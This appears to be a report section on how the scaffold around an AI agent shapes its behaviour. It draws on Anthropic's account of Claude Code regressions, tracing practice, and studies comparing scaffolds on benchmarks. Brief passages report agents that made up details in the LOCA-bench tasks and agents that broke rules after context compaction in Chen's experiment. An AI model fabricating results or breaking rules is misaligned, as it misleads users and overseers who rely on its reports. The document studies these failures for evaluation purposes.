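Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found the results worse. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and restored high effort as the default, with an even higher setting for Opus 4.7.

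To save money and time, the scaffold was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The server's cache had expired by then, so shortening the context would lose nothing from it. Because of a bug, the scaffold also had the API keep only the latest block of reasoning on every later request in the session. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the server from reusing its cached work, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

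The third change was an instruction added in response to Opus 4.7's long answers. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

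Anthropic's tests missed these problems for several reasons. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. The evaluations were too narrow to detect the effect of the length limits. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and it passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most of the command-line sessions staff used for testing.

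People often leave a session for an hour in real use, though this may be unusual in a test. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) mentions having 11 such sessions open and says he probably spends more time in them than in new ones.

Anthropic says users' feedback and reproducible examples helped it find the faults, but it still took more than a week to identify and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug. Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

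InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match. The saved sessions showed that Claude's behaviour had changed, but they weren't enough to identify the three causes.

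A trace of the full requests would have revealed more. The instruction to delete reasoning was a request setting, so a transcript could look normal while the model received much less. Even a trace without message text could have exposed the problem, because the number of tokens read from the cache, one of OpenTelemetry's recommended fields, should have fallen on turn after turn. But OpenTelemetry's list has no field for reasoning effort, so a standard trace could have missed the first change.

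Anthropic now plans to test every system prompt change on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

### Privacy, storage and hidden steps

The most useful parts of a trace are often the most sensitive. If the trace stores the raw order data, many of the shop's developers can read the card number that the middleware removed from the model's input. The trace should record that the middleware removed a card number, but not the number itself.

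Chronicle removes secrets before it saves anything, which is safer than cleaning up a log later. But if the software also removes details that the model did receive, such as the customer's address, a developer cannot rebuild the exact context. OpenTelemetry leaves out message content by default because of privacy and cost. For systems in public use where these are a concern, it recommends storing the content separately under its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace. That seems the best compromise for the shop, because developers can diagnose most problems from timings and token counts alone, and a few authorised people can open the messages when a customer complains.

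A scaffold needs less storage if it uses an event log. In a run of 50 calls that each add 1,000 tokens of English text, saving every context in full would take about 5 MB. Saving each event once would take about 200 KB, and the scaffold could rebuild each context by applying its assembly rule to the log.

With a hosted model, though, even a perfect trace of the scaffold shows the model's input only as it was sent in the request. It doesn't include any system message the server adds, the text of encrypted reasoning, or the result of compaction on the server, unless the server returns a readable summary, as Anthropic's does.

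A developer can still look for indirect signs of such changes. The response normally includes the number of input tokens, and an unexpected rise or fall suggests that something between the scaffold and the model has added or removed text, though the count doesn't show what the text was. Providers could also return a fingerprint of the final token sequence with each response. Developers still couldn't read the hidden parts, but they could tell when identical requests began to produce different contexts.

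## How much of an agent's behaviour depends on the scaffold

Three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code led users to complain about the models, though the models had not changed. Replacing the whole scaffold might affect an agent's behaviour far more than these small edits did, and some developers argue that the scaffold now matters as much as the model.

The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. At the same reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in another, and the cost fell from about $26,100 to $17,300. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases. On one public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for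 software tasks, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. Changing the scaffold made a larger difference (34 points) than changing the model (22 points).

Other experiments have found almost no difference between scaffolds. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the scaffold's effect, researchers have to test each scaffold with the same model, reasoning effort, tasks, and limits on time and tokens. They also have to decide whether the tools count as part of the scaffold. A company choosing between two ready-made agents should let each use its own tools, but a researcher who wants to know whether planning helps has to give both agents the same tools.

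*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with predictions registered in advance and three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, or by 14 points if runs that failed because of a bug count as wrong answers. But the scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting that was the worst scaffold for Opus, had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from the tools, the way the scaffolds organised the work, or both.

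Repeated runs are necessary because agents are inconsistent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 27 points (four tasks), while the noise in a single trial was 13 points (two tasks). Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing resources available to an agent can also change its coding score by more than the few points that often separate the top models.

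A model may also perform better in a scaffold that its developer used in training. Outsiders usually can't check this, so the best they can do is test models from several developers and see whether each does best in its own developer's scaffold.

### How much variation comes from each

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the model, the task and the scaffold each affect whether an agent succeeds. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, for more than 25,000 runs. They used separate test questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then used those estimates to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%,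 and the scaffold for 1.5%.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of models and scaffolds. The models ranged from one released in 2024 to a much stronger one from late 2025, but both scaffolds were simple loops, ReAct and a version with structured tool calls. Three similar models in two very different scaffolds could have produced the opposite result. The study is good evidence that swapping one simple loop for another has little effect, but it doesn't show that the choice of scaffold matters little in general.

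In another experiment, the researchers put steps from an earlier successful run into the context. On routine tasks such as predicting a material's properties, one or two steps were enough to improve results. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when the context contained nearly the whole solution.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a wider range of scaffolds. Their main data cover 29,923 runs with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

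reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS/n_S + V_e/(n_T n_S)).

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT measures how much the models' relative performance changes with the task, and V_MS measures how much it changes with the scaffold. V_e is the remaining variance, and n_T and n_S are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but does not change V_MS/n_S. In these data, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

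The benchmarks ranked combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. When Hardy and colleagues pooled all nine benchmarks, models and scaffolds were about equally likely to account for more of the variation. This is the best support for the claim that the two matter equally, but it is weak because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score much.

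### Coding agents in different scaffolds

Several tests of coding agents have found little difference between a general scaffold and one built for the model. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, compared those two products with METR's own scaffolds, which are not optimised for any one family of models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the results. GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

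Both products are designed for people who check in on the work, which may have hurt their performance in a fully automated test. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering more help, although the test had no user.

Later results are mostly similar. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private tasks, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's framework and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's framework and 54.4% in the neutral one. The averages may combine opposite effects. Compared with the neutral framework, Opus scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's on repository tasks and 24 points higher on contest problems. However, there were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the results.

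*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a larger study from Shandong University, with five models and nearly 500 tasks. The most elaborate and most minimal scaffolds had equivalent success rates to within five percentage points, although a third scaffold did worse. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold changed it on the same percentage.

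The scaffold has a clearer effect on cost, which varied up to threefold in the Shandong study. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in each of the three scaffolds tested.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that the scaffold OpenCode used forty times as many tokens as another scaffold, Goose, with success rates at most 8 percentage points apart. The fortyfold figure is probably wrong. It implies that Goose used about 13,000 tokens per task over an average of 18 turns, or fewer than 800 per turn. A scaffold that resends its instructions and history on every call would need far more, so Goose's reported total may leave out most of its input.

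### LOCA-bench and training with a particular scaffold

A more elaborate scaffold can also make an agent worse. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested agents on tasks such as finding every exam date in a student's course pages and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. They can add more courses and emails without changing the task. With 128,000 tokens of data to read, Claude Opus 4.5 scored as follows:

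| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 34.0% |
| ReAct, plus scripts that call tools (the researchers' version) | 40.0% |
| ReAct, plus scripts that call tools (Anthropic's version) | 49.3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent framework | 26.7% |

The fall from 34.0% to 26.7% is only five or six tasks out of 75, so it could be chance, but the transcripts suggest a cause. The framework encourages the model to use sub-agents, and on some tasks Opus started many of them without the tools they needed. Their failures filled much of its context. It then had to do the work itself, and it eventually made up some of the details.

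*AgencyBench (2026)* found the opposite for the same model. On ten scenarios, Opus 4.5 performed 20.5% better in Anthropic's framework than in the benchmark's general scaffold. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, open-weight models from other companies, improved by 10.6% and 8.6%, and the paper suggests that their developers may have trained them to work with Anthropic's framework.

Zeng and colleagues likewise suspect that Anthropic's version of script-based tool calling did better because it matches Claude's training. Neither group had direct evidence about the training, and a well-designed scaffold would also raise the scores of several companies' models. Mavrin's work on gpt-oss is stronger evidence that training can tie a model to particular tools and formats.

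### One changed instruction in three environments

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) asks whether a general change to a scaffold can help in some environments without doing harm in others. The agent runs on Codex and uses the same code and prompts in every environment. The baseline version instructs it to continue until the task is complete. The other version, called Stop-and-report, instructs it to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. A short script answers each report by reminding the agent of the goal and telling it to carry on.

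Rodionov developed this instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and tested it on two other benchmarks. On AGI Maze, average scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and fell by 0.2 points in the other. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. These changes are small enough to be noise, but Rodionov acknowledges that they don't prove the instruction is harmless there.

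The ARC-AGI-3 results also include two agents designed for that benchmark. In one, a script restarts the game after a loss. The other also organises the agent's notes by level and attempt and requires a written description of how the game works. Neither gives the model any extra rules or solutions. The scores combine how much of each game the agent completed with how few actions it took:

| Agent | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.5, extra-high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum |
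|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.6% | 50.5% | 70.8% | 89.6% |
| Stop-and-report | 34.9% | 52.4% | 77.3% | 91.0% |
| Stop-and-report with scripted restarts | 45.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% | 93.3% |
| Fully specialised | 53.2% | 71.1% | 92.2% | 97.9% |

At extra-high effort, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the baseline's score by 20 points. Keeping GPT-5.5 and switching to the specialised scaffold raised it by 21. In this case, the scaffold mattered as much as a new model. But the specialised scaffold used about four times as many tokens, weighted by type, while the newer model used about the same number as the old one. Rodionov can't tell how much of the scaffold's gain comes from better organisation and how much from extra computation.

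### Why the results differ

Differences between scaffolds tend to be largest when only one of them suits the task. A coding agent with a command line can search files, edit them and run tests, so a more elaborate scaffold adds little. In a puzzle game, the agent has to keep track of what it has tried, and a scaffold can do much of that for it.

Stronger models can often make up for a poor scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles published scores for fixing software bugs. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but found no such pattern overall.

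Newer figures come from Ramp, a company that sells finance software, so they are weak evidence. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) points out that in Ramp's test, Claude Fable 5.2 lost only 0.4 points in a generic scaffold and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. But general ability evidently doesn't fully explain these differences, because GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8, although the two have almost the same score on a general index of ability.

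Fan and colleagues also found that compaction helped far more with a small context window than with a large one. A feature that saves context can still lower the accuracy of a model that uses it badly. In LOCA-bench, a tool for storing notes raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 21.3% to 30.7% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 8.0%.

### Automated search for better scaffolds

Software can also search for a scaffold that suits a particular model and task. It proposes a change to the prompt, tools or control code, tests the new version on a set of tasks and keeps the change if the score improves. *Mingbird* (2026) lists several such systems, including DSPy, AFlow and ADAS. DSPy optimises prompts, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the scaffold's code. Huxiu describes OpenJarvis, which optimised the software around Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and brought the model's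 accuracy to within 3.2 points of Claude Opus 4.6's. That figure comes from a talk involving one of the researchers, so it needs independent confirmation.

Searches like these can easily make the winning scaffold look better than it is. If a program tries 20 equally good scaffolds and scores each one once, the winner will outscore the rest through luck alone. The search may also find tricks that work only on the tasks it uses. Testing a change on benchmarks that weren't used to choose it, as Rodionov does, is a good safeguard, and researchers should also rerun the winner several times.

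### Reading benchmark scores and safety tests

An agent's benchmark score measures a model in a particular scaffold. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish such scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts or tools. Without that information, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better. *Mingbird* cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between scaffolds. Someone choosing a finished product can compare products directly, but anyone making a claim about the models should test each in several scaffolds.

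For tests of dangerous capabilities, the main risk is underestimating the model. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software bugs with a basic set-up and 62.2% with a better one. A model that fails to carry out a cyberattack in a weak scaffold might succeed in a stronger one, so a failed test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

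Safety tests of agents can err in either direction. Starace also cites a large study by Gringras of six models in four configurations, which found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety once the question format was the same. But an average can miss failures that occur only under certain conditions. The agents in Chen's experiment broke rules only after compaction, so a safety test too short to trigger compaction would have passed them all.

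Testers should therefore use the scaffold the developer will deploy, with the same tools, permissions and compaction settings, and make some runs long enough to trigger compaction. They should also repeat the tests when the scaffold changes, even if the model stays the same.
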